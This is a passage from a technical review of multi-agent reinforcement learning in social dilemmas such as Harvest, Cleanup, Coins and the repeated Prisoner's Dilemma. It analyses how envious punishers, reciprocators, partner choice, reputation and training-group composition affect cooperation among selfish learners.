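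Effective policing did not develop when Hughes, Leibo and colleagues delayed the envy signal. A late penalty probably reaches the punisher after the over-harvester has moved on and another agent is in front of the beam. Guilt has a different weakness in Harvest. Picking an apple may or may not do harm, depending on the exact arrangement of the apples around it. That arrangement changes quickly, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues regard an agent's own lead as a noisy guide to restraint.

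Fines enter the running scores like any other reward, so a 50-point fine lowers the target's score until its effect fades. With γλ = 0.97, the effect takes about 130 steps to shrink to the value of one apple. While the target's score is low, the envious agent has little reason to fine it again, even if the target goes back to over-picking.

### How much envy a punisher needs

Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a credible enforcer was not written for grid games, but it gives a rough idea of how much envy the beam requires. With c, the cost per unit removed, at 0.02 for the beam, the condition for one enforcer among five players becomes

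α / (4 × (1 + α)) > 0.02, which gives α > 0.087

An envy weight of about 0.09 would therefore be enough, far below the α = 5 that worked best in the 2018 experiments. This calculation treats the whole episode as one round with a single final payoff. It assumes that players know an enforcer is present and don't retaliate, and that the enforcer can choose the size of the fine.

The last assumption matters because a hit always removes 50, however small the target's lead. Suppose one agent is g apples ahead of the punisher, where g is less than 49, and the other three are level with it. A hit removes an envy penalty of αg/4. It costs the punisher 1 and leaves it one point behind each of the other three, which adds 3α/4 in envy. Firing is therefore worthwhile if

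g > 3 + 4/α

With α = 0.09, the punisher would wait until the over-harvester led by more than 47 apples, by which time the patch might be gone. With α = 5, it would punish at a lead of four. Strong envy may be useful mainly because it makes the punisher act early, not because the threat would otherwise lack credibility.

The Harvest result is still surprising, because in Fehr and Schmidt's model a lone enforcer without guilt would free ride and punish nobody. One possible explanation is that chasing and fining others takes time away from picking, so the punisher keeps falling behind even if it never limits its own harvest. An orchard can also survive one over-harvester more easily than five. The lone punisher might then be a free rider itself, benefiting from the restraint it imposes on the other four.

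### A stable mixture instead of a critical mass

The short-term payoff model that produced the guilt threshold, in which x of the N agents cooperate and defecting pays d instead of c, can also describe punishment. An envious cooperator is behind each of the N − x defectors by d − c, so its envy, and with it the amount of fining, grows in proportion to

(d − c) × (1 − x/N)

Let κ_D be the loss that each unit of this quantity imposes on a defector. Let κ_C be the corresponding loss to a cooperator, which includes the cost of firing and any stray hits. Then the payoffs are

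defector: d − κ_D (d − c)(1 − x/N)

cooperator: c − κ_C (d − c)(1 − x/N)

Cooperation pays more if (κ_D − κ_C)(1 − x/N) > 1, which simplifies to

x/N < 1 − 1 / (κ_D − κ_C)

If κ_D − κ_C is 2, an agent does better by cooperating than by defecting until half the group cooperates. If it is 5, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. If it is 1 or less, cooperating is never better.

The inequality points the opposite way from the one for guilt, which needs a critical mass of cooperators before it can sustain cooperation. Envious agents punish most heavily when nearly everyone defects, which is when the group most needs pressure to cooperate. As cooperation spreads, they have less to envy and fine less, until a further cooperator would earn more by defecting. The group therefore moves towards the same mix of cooperators and defectors whether it starts with too few cooperators or too many. Few members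 need social preferences, because the fines change what selfish learners earn.

But the mixture is never fully cooperative, and the fining never stops. Take d = 3, c = 1, κ_D = 6 and κ_C = 1. When 80 per cent of the group cooperates, a defector gets 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and a cooperator gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Without fining, a cooperator would get 1, so the long-term gain from a healthy orchard has to make up for the loss of 0.4.

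The model also assumes that a fine turns a defector into a cooperator, and that payoffs change linearly with the number of cooperators. One referee of the paper by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues questioned the second assumption. It probably fails in Harvest, where a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. A fifth over-harvester could do far more damage than the first, or none if the patches are already bare.

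### Why fines do not get a river cleaned

In Cleanup, envy did not increase cooperation. Cooperating in Harvest only requires agents to stop picking apples, so a fined agent can cooperate by doing almost anything else. A fined agent in Cleanup can respond by standing still, wandering or staying out of the beam's range, none of which removes waste. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues allow that punishment may help agents to explore, but it doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation, that the pattern of fines contains too little information for an agent to learn a whole new behaviour from it.

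An envious agent responds to how many apples others have eaten recently, so it is as likely to spare an idle agent as one that cleans the river. If the envious agent goes to clean, it falls further behind and becomes more envious. At the start of an episode, when the river is saturated and nobody can eat, it envies no one and has no reason to fine anyone.

People playing Cleanup knew that dirt slows apple growth, so they could interpret a fine as a demand to clean, but to an agent that has never learned to clean, a fine is only a loss that came after eating.

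### Who pays for the punishment

Each hit in Harvest destroys 51 units of reward, so it benefits the group only if it leads to at least 51 more apples. If somebody picks each apple as soon as it grows, a bare spot regrows about 50 times in an episode with three apples nearby, but only 20 times with two. Very roughly, a hit has to keep two spots from dropping from three nearby apples to two for a whole episode to make up for the reward it destroys. Saving the last apple in a patch could gain the group more, while a hit late in the episode can hardly ever lead to enough extra apples.

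Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe the cooperation that envy produced as grossly inefficient, because fines consumed huge amounts of the group's reward. They note that people in laboratory games also lose a lot to punishment. An experimenter who can choose every agent's preferences may be able to get restraint while losing less reward. Wei and colleagues kept the same fine in Harvest and Cleanup and compared inequity-averse agents with agents that combined altruism and a preference for equality. The altruistic agents earned more in total and shared it more equally. But we can learn little from that comparison about a group in which four of the five agents are selfish.

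The punisher loses only one of the 51 units, but it also loses eating time while it aims, and everyone who holds back shares the benefit. Agents that leave the punishing to others are called second-order free riders. They may cooperate in the game itself, but they don't help enforce cooperation. A lone envious agent cannot avoid supporting such free riders, because its selfish companions lose 1 unit for each hit they make and have no immediate reason to fire. When there are several envious agents, a hit by one reduces the envy of all those that were behind the target, so each has some reason to wait for another to fire.

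Punished agents can retaliate. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a lone enforcer with α = 5 in a group of five will pay up to 0.21 units for each unit it removes from a target, and retaliation takes one unit from the enforcer for each unit it removed. By this reckoning, the threat of punishment is no longer credible if targets retaliate after about one punishment in five.

Selfish learners may find retaliation hard to learn, however. Firing back immediately reduces their reward by 1, and its only benefit is that the punisher might fire less often later. That benefit is delayed and noisy, like the benefit of leaving apples to regrow, so the difficulty that makes selfish agents over-harvest may also protect the punisher from retaliation.

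Envious targets have a more immediate motive. Suppose all five agents are envious with α = 5 and have equal scores when one of them takes a hit. The target falls about 50 points behind everyone else, and its envy penalty on that step is nearly 250. It can reduce this penalty at once by lowering the other agents' scores, whether or not they fired at it. A group of five envious agents could end up in feuds that a group with a single envious agent would avoid.

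### Punishing success

Envious agents dislike being behind, whether or not the other agent got ahead by defecting. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues demonstrated this in another version of their two-room game, in which the left room began with twice as many apples as the right one. The right agent could press a button that removed every apple its neighbour had not yet collected. Selfish learners did not press it, but envious agents did, although they gained no apples and the neighbour had done nothing except start in the better room.

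Envy works in Harvest because the agents that eat fastest are often the ones that damage the orchard. But an envious agent also fines an agent that gets ahead by picking quickly from a dense patch, which does little harm, and the fines teach that agent to be less productive. An agent that eats slowly but takes the last apple from one patch after another does much more harm. It may never be ahead, in which case it isn't fined and doesn't learn to stop.

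The same problem would arise if some agents were better foragers or received more reward per apple. A punisher could then keep fining them however carefully they harvested, and they could stop the fines only by learning to eat less than their share.

### Paying agents to punish

Envy solves the second-order free-rider problem by giving the punisher an internal reward for punishing. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested what happens when selfish learners have to learn to punish without that reward. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds in each of 2,000 episodes, and the researchers ran every experiment 20 times. After each round, an agent could punish its own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment.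 Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3.

The environment paid agents for punishing defectors. When the payment was 7, agents still had a net loss of 3 each time they punished a defector, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. This was true even when agents could choose their partners by reputation and punishing a defector improved the punisher's reputation. When the payment was 12, agents had a net gain of 2 each time, and every population converged to cooperation.

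Until about episode 140, the direct punishers often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation, and defection stayed high until about episode 350. Once the agents had learned to punish only defectors, cooperation rose quickly. Defectors then became scarce, so there was less to earn by punishing. Punishment declined, and cooperation levelled off lower than in the populations with third-party punishment. Without partner choice, it also fluctuated as free riding and punishment rose and fell in turn. This resembles the mixture in the payoff model, where enforcement also weakens as it reduces defection.

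Populations that could punish both directly and as third parties cooperated most and learned fastest, but earned the least because they kept punishing cooperators. Direct punishment alone produced less cooperation but the highest total reward.

These results don't show that selfish agents will police themselves, because the environment specified who counted as a defector and rewarded agents for punishing them. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) notes that most work combining punishment with deep reinforcement learning still relies on punishment rules supplied from outside.

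Agents that design their own rules may not choose to pay for punishment either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for three environments, including a public-goods game in which a player could give up 1 token to take 3 from another. In 30 runs, they never proposed that agents pay to punish one another. They proposed many penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to administer.

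### Adapting punishment to the offender

A more recent method is meant to work without envy or an external definition of defection. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a separate network that learns which of another player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. The network assigns a probability to each possible action, and any action with an above-average probability counts as a defection. The researchers then froze this network and trained the agent to play.

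The agent fines worse defections more heavily. In a public-goods game with several levels of contribution, giving nothing drew the full fine, two low contribution levels drew 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution drew none. The agent also tracks whether its fines work. It divides play into periods, and the chance that it punishes a player's next defection is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishing that player failed. After six failures in ten periods, for example, the chance is 0.4.

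Tang and colleagues trained groups of such agents in four grid games, with five runs of each. The table gives the collective reward from the game, leaving out fines and the cost of imposing them:

| Game | Number of agents | Full method | Untrained defection network | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | 2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 4 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
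| Hunting stags | 4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gathering berries | 12 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came from knowing what to punish. Adapting how often to punish made almost no difference in these groups, because everyone soon learned to avoid fines. It did matter against opponents programmed always to defect, where the agent that always punished kept paying to impose fines that had no effect.

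The snow game is relevant to the failure of envy in Cleanup because it also requires agents to do some work. Agents fined for their actions instead of their wealth learned to clear all the snow. The snow game is easier, though, because clearing snow brings an immediate reward and cleaning the river does not. Clearing a pile gives every agent 6 points and takes 4 from the agent that clears it, so that agent has a net gain of 2.

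In the four grid games, every agent was a punisher. The number of punishers matters, as Tang and colleagues' analysis of a five-player public-goods game shows. A contributed token returns 0.6 to its owner, so withholding it gains 0.4. If all four other players fine the free rider, each fine need only exceed 0.1 to make withholding unprofitable. By the same arithmetic, a lone punisher's fine must exceed 0.4. The experiments used a fine of 0.7, and the punisher lost the same amount. A lone punisher that fined four free riders would lose 2.8 in that round, and if all four then contributed, it would gain 2.4 per round. It would have a net gain by the second round of full contributions, provided they kept contributing without further fines.

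Tang and colleagues also tested one of their agents against ordinary learners in this game and in the stag hunt. The opponents moved towards cooperation, and the agent punished less in response. Of the adaptive experiments, this is the closest to a test of a single punisher among selfish learners, but Tang and colleagues report how often the agent punished, not what the agent or the group earned.

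The price of punishment differs enormously between these studies:

| Setting | Cost to the punisher for each unit removed |
|---|---|
| Fining beam in Harvest and Cleanup | 0.02 |
| Cleanup with human players | 0.1 |
| *Internal vs. External* | 0.33 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, before any payment for punishing | 3.3 |

The last three prices exceed the limit of 0.25 for a lone enforcer among five players in Fehr and Schmidt's model. At a price of 1, a fine doesn't narrow the gap between punisher and target, and at 3.3 it widens the gap, so envy would give an agent no reason to punish in the last two settings. Much of the single envious agent's influence in Harvest therefore comes from the very low price of punishing.

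Tang and colleagues' agents punish at a price of 1 because their punishment is set by a formula. Each agent learns how to act in the game but can't learn to stop punishing to avoid this loss, so second-order free riding is impossible by design. When the researchers gave standard learners punishment as an ordinary action, most failed to learn to use it effectively. Rewarding punishment directly could be worse. Under one such method, both agents in the coin game learned to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

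The network's definition of defection is self-centred too, because it marks whatever hurts the punisher. In the coin game, that is the same as defecting. In Harvest, the network might also mark a companion that took a nearby apple from a dense patch, since the punisher could have eaten that apple itself. Another weakness is that the punisher gives up on punishments that don't work. A selfish learner that ignored the early punishments for long enough would face fewer of them later, and could learn that free riding is worthwhile.

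## Minorities that cooperate only with those who cooperate back

Free riders can exploit a guilty agent because it cleans whether or not they do, and an envious agent loses reward each time it fines someone. A conditional cooperator avoids both problems by withdrawing cooperation when a partner defects. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the partner's previous move in each later round.

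### A teacher that withdraws its cooperation

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested conditional cooperation in a two-player game called Coins. A player gained 1 point for taking any coin and lost 2 points whenever the other player took a coin of its colour. One player, the teacher, followed a fixed policy, and a selfish learner trained against it. The learner learned to take every coin when the teacher always left the learner's coins alone. It also learned to do this, but more slowly, when the teacher took every coin. It learned to cooperate when the teacher followed a version of tit-for-tat, and both players then earned more than when the teacher took every coin.

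Tit-for-tat is hard to apply in Coins because a move on the grid isn't labelled as cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich first trained two pairs of policies, one rewarded for the sum of both players' points and the other for each player's own. These serve as the teacher's cooperative and defecting behaviour. During the game, the teacher compares each of its partner's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards, and estimates how much the partner gained:

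debit = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C)

Here Q is the partner's expected total reward, s is the situation, a is the action the partner took, and a_C is the cooperative action. The teacher adds up these debits and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold. Once the total crosses the threshold, the teacher defects for k turns, where k is just large enough that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, with α above 1. For example, if the partner gained 1 point, loses 0.1 points in each turn of mutual defection, and α is 2, the teacher defects for 21 turns. It then cooperates again, whatever the partner did during those turns.

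Because the debit measures gains, a partner that takes an unusual route to its own coin isn't punished for it. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a stricter rule that defected for the rest of the game after any action its cooperative policy would not have taken. It behaved almost exactly like a pure defector:

| Fixed policy in Coins | Points when two copies meet | Points lost to a defector, compared with defecting | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
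|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat version | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Defect forever after any deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The last column shows that only the tit-for-tat version made cooperation the better choice for a selfish partner, which explains what the learners did. It still lost 16 points to a defector because it kept offering to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each round of punishment to limit this loss.

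The teacher experiment is a favourable case, however, because the learner met the same teacher in every episode, so all of its partners were reciprocators, and the teacher's policy was fixed. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, but training was too unstable.

### One ninth or five ninths

How many reciprocators does it take if the other partners always defect? Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperators earn 2 each and mutual defectors 0, while a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator −2. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. A player can then expect these totals:

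| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −2 | 20 |
| Always defect | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | −20 | 20 |

If a share p of partners plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, then over ten expected rounds tit-for-tat earns 20p − 2(1 − p) and constant defection earns 4p. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more when p is above 1/9. With n expected rounds the threshold is 1/(n − 1), which is 1/4 for five rounds and about 2 per cent for fifty. In a group of five whose members play each other in pairs, a single reciprocator makes up 1/4 of each selfish player's partners, which is above the 1/9 threshold for ten rounds.

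Reciprocators also have little to lose, because each defector can take advantage of them only in the first round, when they lose 2 points. By the co-player baseline, defectors exploit reciprocators when p is below 1/9, but once p exceeds 1/11, reciprocators earn more than they would if everyone defected.

No share of unconditional cooperators has the same effect. Against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection earns 40 and tit-for-tat 20, and against a partner that always defects, constant defection is again better, by 2. Unconditional cooperators even undo the work of reciprocators. If a share u of partners always cooperates, tit-for-tat beats constant defection only when

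p > u + 1/9

A prosocial minority of 30 per cent would therefore be large enough if all its members reciprocated, but not if half of them cooperated unconditionally.

The figure of 1/9 assumes that a selfish player can switch from constant defection to tit-for-tat in one step. A learner that can't remember what its partner did can only change how often it cooperates with everyone. Always cooperating beats always defecting only if 20p − 20(1 − p) > 4p, or p > 5/9, so reciprocators would have to be a majority. Memory is therefore essential, and Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that players without it cannot sustain cooperation in Coins either. Memory makes reciprocity possible but doesn't guarantee it, because constant defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in the simplest repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium can attract learners more strongly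 than cooperation does.

### Pretending to be a reciprocator

If two selfish players know when the game will end, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Cooperating in the round before can't bring about cooperation in the last, so they don't cooperate then either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed that this argument can fail when players are uncertain about each other. If a selfish player thinks its partner might always play tit-for-tat, it has a reason to keep that partner cooperating. And if the partner suspects the same of the selfish player, the selfish player gains by acting like a tit-for-tat player until near the end.

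A simplified calculation with the payoffs above shows how small the suspicion can be. Suppose n rounds remain and a player puts the chance that its partner is a reciprocator at q. It can defect from now on, or cooperate until the partner defects or the last round arrives. Against a reciprocator, defecting now earns 4 and waiting earns 2n + 2. Against a selfish partner that never cooperates again after a defection, the worst outcome for the player who waits is that the partner cooperates once more and then defects. Waiting then earns 0 and defecting now earns 4. Waiting is better on average if

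q(2n − 2) > 4(1 − q), which simplifies to n > 2/q − 1

With a 10 per cent chance of a reciprocator, a selfish player cooperates while more than 19 rounds remain. With a 2 per cent chance, it cooperates while more than 99 remain, which is still most of a thousand-round game. In principle, the group need not contain any reciprocators, as long as the players believe that it might.

A learner comes to expect reciprocation only through experience. It has to meet reciprocators often enough for their effect to show up among all its encounters with defectors. It also has to cooperate for several rounds in a row to find out how much it gains by cooperating with a reciprocator. An agent that mostly defects and tries cooperation one time in ten will cooperate five times in a row about once in 100,000 attempts. To learn a policy of cooperating until near the end, it must also keep track of the round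 and its partner's record. The selfish players in Mao and colleagues' simulation did learn to delay defection, but they chose from a preset list of rules that included doing so.

### Reciprocating and learning at the same time

The fixed teacher in Coins started with knowledge of what counted as cooperation. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) replaced it with a Reciprocator, an agent that learns the game alongside its partner and receives an extra reward for returning favours and harms.

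A Reciprocator estimates how much each of its partner's actions raised or lowered its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does in that situation. It makes the same estimate of its own effect on the partner. The difference accumulates in a balance:

B_t = B_(t−1) + (partner's effect on the Reciprocator) − (Reciprocator's effect on the partner)

The extra reward on each step is the previous balance multiplied by the Reciprocator's current effect on its partner. If the balance is 3 and the Reciprocator takes an action that benefits its partner by 2, it receives 6 and the balance falls by 2. If the balance is −3, it receives 6 for an action that harms its partner by 2. The Reciprocator is therefore prosocial only towards partners that have treated it well. It rewards and punishes with ordinary moves, so it needs no fining beam.

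In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners scored −1.98 each. When a selfish learner was paired with a Reciprocator instead, the Reciprocator scored −1.03 and the selfish learner −1.06, close to the score of about −1 for mutual cooperation. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to pick up mostly its own coins, and both earned positive rewards.

When Zhou and colleagues estimated returns from sampled games instead of computing them exactly, however, the Reciprocator alternated between cooperating with its partner and exploiting it. Once the selfish learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer differed from its usual behavior, so it earned no credit in the balance. The Reciprocator then followed its ordinary reward and began to exploit its partner. The partner responded by defecting more often, which restored the extra reward and led the Reciprocator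 back to cooperation. A minority of such agents might therefore sometimes exploit the selfish learners, as well as being exploited by them.

Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs of agents and set the balance between the two kinds of reward by hand. The agents could see the whole game and each other's rewards.

### Selfish learners with unequal learning rates

Reciprocity can also become established when every agent learns only from its own reward. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Each learner's strategy consisted of its probability of cooperating after its partner had cooperated (reciprocity) and its probability of cooperating after its partner had defected (forgiveness). Both started at random values. At every step, each learner moved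 its strategy in the direction that would most increase its average payoff.

When all agents learned at the same rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but still averaged 0.2, nearly all of them cooperated. Their strategies ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, which almost always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

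The explanation starts from a simple threshold. Let r be the difference between a partner's two probabilities, so that r is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what others do. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, one more cooperative move costs c and brings back b × r. It pays only if

r > c/b

In these simulations c/b was one half, as in the payoffs used above. The 5/9 for learners without memory is the same threshold, adjusted for the 10 per cent chance that the game ends before the partner can respond. With random starting values, only one strategy in eight has an r above one half, so at first defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, and everyone becomes less cooperative.

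Fast learners quickly lose both their reciprocity and their forgiveness. Slow learners have hardly changed their strategies by the time most of the others defect. From then on, they lose their forgiveness but keep nearly all their reciprocity, because they rarely meet cooperation and how they respond to it hardly affects their payoff. Some of them therefore arrive at a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation worthwhile for others, and reciprocity spreads again.

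Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that had learned at different rates until then still reached cooperation after switching to a sufficiently low common rate, while those that had learned at a single rate still ended in defection after switching to different ones. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived the early decline.

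For a while, the slow learners act as a reciprocating minority, although each learns only to increase its own payoff. The fixed teacher in Coins is the extreme case, with a learning rate of zero. But unequal rates can only preserve existing reciprocity, not create it, so the outcome depends heavily on the random starting strategies. A neural network that starts a grid game by moving randomly provides no comparable stock of tit-for-tat players. The simulated learners also had exact information about which change would benefit them against the whole population. For many payoff values, only some runs with populations of ten reached cooperation. Small random disturbances also led large populations with equal learning rates to cooperate, but did not have this effect on an isolated pair.

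### Leaving a defector

A player who can't retaliate may still be able to leave. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed selfish learners who cannot reciprocate because each has a single probability of cooperating. Under a rule called out-for-tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Otherwise the learner gets a new random partner.

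Suppose half the population always cooperates and half always defects. A learner who cooperates in the first round has an even chance of meeting a cooperator and keeping that partner. Otherwise it draws a new one, so its next partner cooperates with probability 3/4. A learner who defects always draws a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. If everyone instead cooperates half the time, all partners are alike and keeping one brings no benefit. In general, cooperating in the first round raises the next partner's probability of cooperating by an amount equal to the variance of that probability across the population.

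In a game of two rounds, cooperating costs c each time and can improve only the second partner. The learner therefore becomes more cooperative on average if

b × variance > 2c

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8 times c. (The paper gives 4 times, but its own formula implies 8.) Longer games relax the requirement. When a share m always cooperates and the rest always defect, the variance is m(1 − m). With the simulation values, b = 3 and c = 0.1, a share of about 7 per cent would be enough. These agents cooperate with everyone they meet, but the matching rule puts conditions on who gets to meet them.

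Variance can also arise during learning. When Russell and colleagues started every agent at a probability of one half, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cluster of cooperators, because chance experiences then made the agents differ more. These clusters coexisted with clusters of defectors, and the analysis predicts that average behaviour falls short of full cooperation. Defection took over when pairs always stayed together or always separated.

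Over two rounds, a rule that kept pairs together only when both defected worked as well as out-for-tat. Trapping a defector with another defector also makes defection less attractive. But the researchers imposed these rules, and the agents could not choose their own. Earlier work reviewed in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* found that partner choice may benefit either cooperators or defectors, depending on how agents choose and the penalty for a refusal. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments on punishment, agents did learn whom to choose, and they came to prefer cooperators and those who punished only defectors. Populations that combined partner choice with direct punishment cooperated more than those with direct punishment alone.

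Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, come closest to studying the mixture of prosocial and selfish learners considered here. They let agents choose partners in populations that mixed moral types, including agents that maximise good outcomes, agents that follow norms and agents that weigh several virtues. They varied how common each type was and found that certain types steered selfish agents towards cooperating more, so the kind of prosocial preference matters here, as it did for guilt and envy.

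### One cooperator among scripted defectors

Reputation lets a player respond to how a partner has treated others. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes *COOPER*, a method in which each agent learns both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements, using only its own reward from the game. Agents meet in random pairs and also share their opinions with their neighbours in a network.

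In one experiment, Song and colleagues placed a single such learner among nine agents that defect by default. The learner kept cooperating, its good reputation spread, and the other nine began to cooperate with it. It then rated them more highly, and as those ratings spread, they also began to cooperate with one another. The learner had the most influence when it was well connected in the network.

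However, the nine defectors were scripted and did not learn. They cooperated with any partner whose reputation exceeded 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and everyone started at 0. Each time a partner cooperated, its reputation rose by 0.25, so cooperating three times in a row was enough even without gossip. The defectors were therefore conditional cooperators that would not cooperate first. The experiment shows that one selfish learner can start cooperation among reciprocators, which is almost the reverse of showing that reciprocators can restrain selfish learners.

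Another of the experiments suggests that unconditional cooperators can be exploited. The learner played with two of them, two of the scripted defectors and five agents that used a version of tit-for-tat. It cooperated less with the unconditional cooperators than with the rest, but it did not defect on them completely, apparently because the others would have found out.

Song and colleagues also trained groups in which all ten agents learned. These groups cooperated much more than ordinary selfish learners, but every member used the new method, so this result doesn't show what a minority of such agents could achieve.

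### Why large groups are harder

Players in all of these games meet in pairs, so a reciprocator can refuse to cooperate with one defector without hurting anyone else. In a public-goods game, withholding a contribution hurts contributors and free riders alike. The following calculations, which are not experimental results, illustrate this difficulty.

In the token game with five players, 10 tokens each per round and a = 0.4, a selfish player saves 6 tokens by not contributing. If a lone reciprocator responds by withholding its own 10 tokens in the next round, the selfish player loses only 4, which is too little to deter it. If two reciprocators withhold their tokens, it loses 8, which is enough if they respond only to that player.

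But with three selfish players in the group, the reciprocators have to decide how to treat a mixture of contributors and free riders. Suppose they contribute only after rounds in which all three selfish players contributed. A selfish player's contribution then prompts them to contribute only if the other two selfish players contribute as well. If each of those two does so with probability x, the contribution brings back 8x² on average, which exceeds its cost of 6 only when x is above 0.87. The rule can protect cooperation that is already nearly complete, but it gives selfish learners no reason to start contributing.

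Suppose instead that the reciprocators match the average contribution of the three. If one player contributes 10 tokens, each reciprocator then gives only 3.3 more, which returns 2.7 to the player who gave up 6. Under this rule, every contribution brings some reward, but always less than the player gave up.

Mistakes are also more damaging in larger groups. Suppose every player accidentally fails to contribute 5 per cent of the time, and a reciprocator withholds after any round in which another member failed to contribute. Accidents alone will make it withhold after 19 per cent of rounds in a group of five and 92 per cent in a group of fifty. When one reciprocator withholds, the others may mistake that for free riding and withhold too.

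Cleanup adds a coordination problem. The tit-for-tat teacher in Coins relies on players being able to combine any of their cooperative policies without loss. In Cleanup, five agents that each expect somebody else to clean would leave the river dirty, even if each would be a good partner to a cleaner. An agent in the orchard might be free riding or doing its part in a sensible division of labour.

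In Harvest, a reciprocator would withdraw cooperation by picking too many apples itself. This might strip a patch for the rest of the episode, leaving the reciprocator no way to forgive others by resuming cooperation there. A fine would at least penalize the agent that over-harvested, rather than everyone who uses the patch.

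## How fixed and changing group composition in training affects the result

The single envious agent that restrained a group in Harvest had learned alongside its four selfish companions since their first random moves. It might have much less influence on selfish agents that already knew how to strip an orchard, or in a group whose members changed from one episode to the next. Experimenters put training groups together in four main ways:

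| Regime | Companions | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed group | The same from start to finish | The same from start to finish |
| Population sampling | A fresh draw from a larger set each episode | The same from start to finish |
| Randomised preferences | The same or a fresh draw | A fresh draw each episode |
| Selection | A fresh draw from a larger set | Change over generations, as successful agents leave more copies |

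### What a fixed group can show

Fixed groups are still common. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) studied agents that care about particular neighbours in a social network. It ran 20 copies of Harvest or Cleanup in parallel, and the whole group played in every copy.

A result from a group with fixed membership is evidence about agents that adapted to one another. In the Harvest experiment, the envious agent could fine the selfish learners before over-picking became a habit. An envious newcomer might not have the same effect on selfish agents that had already trained without it. If those agents had stopped learning, fines could change their behaviour only through any memory they have within an episode. If they were still learning, they would begin each episode by stripping the orchard, leaving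 the newcomer little to protect. The selfish agents in the original group might also stop holding back if the envious agent left.

Drawing groups at random from a larger population can change the incentives even if the share of prosocial agents stays the same. In a fixed group of five with one enforcer, the selfish members always face that enforcer. If each episode instead draws five agents from a population of 30 that includes six enforcers, a selfish agent has at least one enforcer among its four companions 63 per cent of the time. This is above the 51 per cent that a selfish player needed in order to cooperate in the earlier example from Fehr and Schmidt's punishment game. With only three enforcers among the 30, the figure falls to 37 per cent, and free riding is again the better choice unless the agent can tell when an enforcer is present.

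### How roles lock in

Agents in a fixed group often adapt by dividing the work, and the division tends to become permanent. In a simplified case, an agent either eats or cleans for a whole episode and eats with probability p. Under a standard policy-gradient update, its tendency to eat changes on average in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (return from eating − return from cleaning)

The product of the first two factors is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01. An agent that eats in one episode out of a hundred therefore learns about 25 times more slowly from the same difference in returns than an agent that eats in half of its episodes. It has also had little practice at foraging, which makes the switch even harder. The same lack of practice may have kept the guilty cleaners at the river.

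In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), selfish agents trained in a version of Cleanup, then continued training while exchanging growing shares of their rewards. After the selfish stage, three players cleaned the river at the beginning of each episode. By the end of the exchange stage, one of them cleaned full-time.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that take on the prosocial work and keep doing it no matter how radically the group's composition changes between episodes. They see this specialisation as a failure of training to produce general policies.

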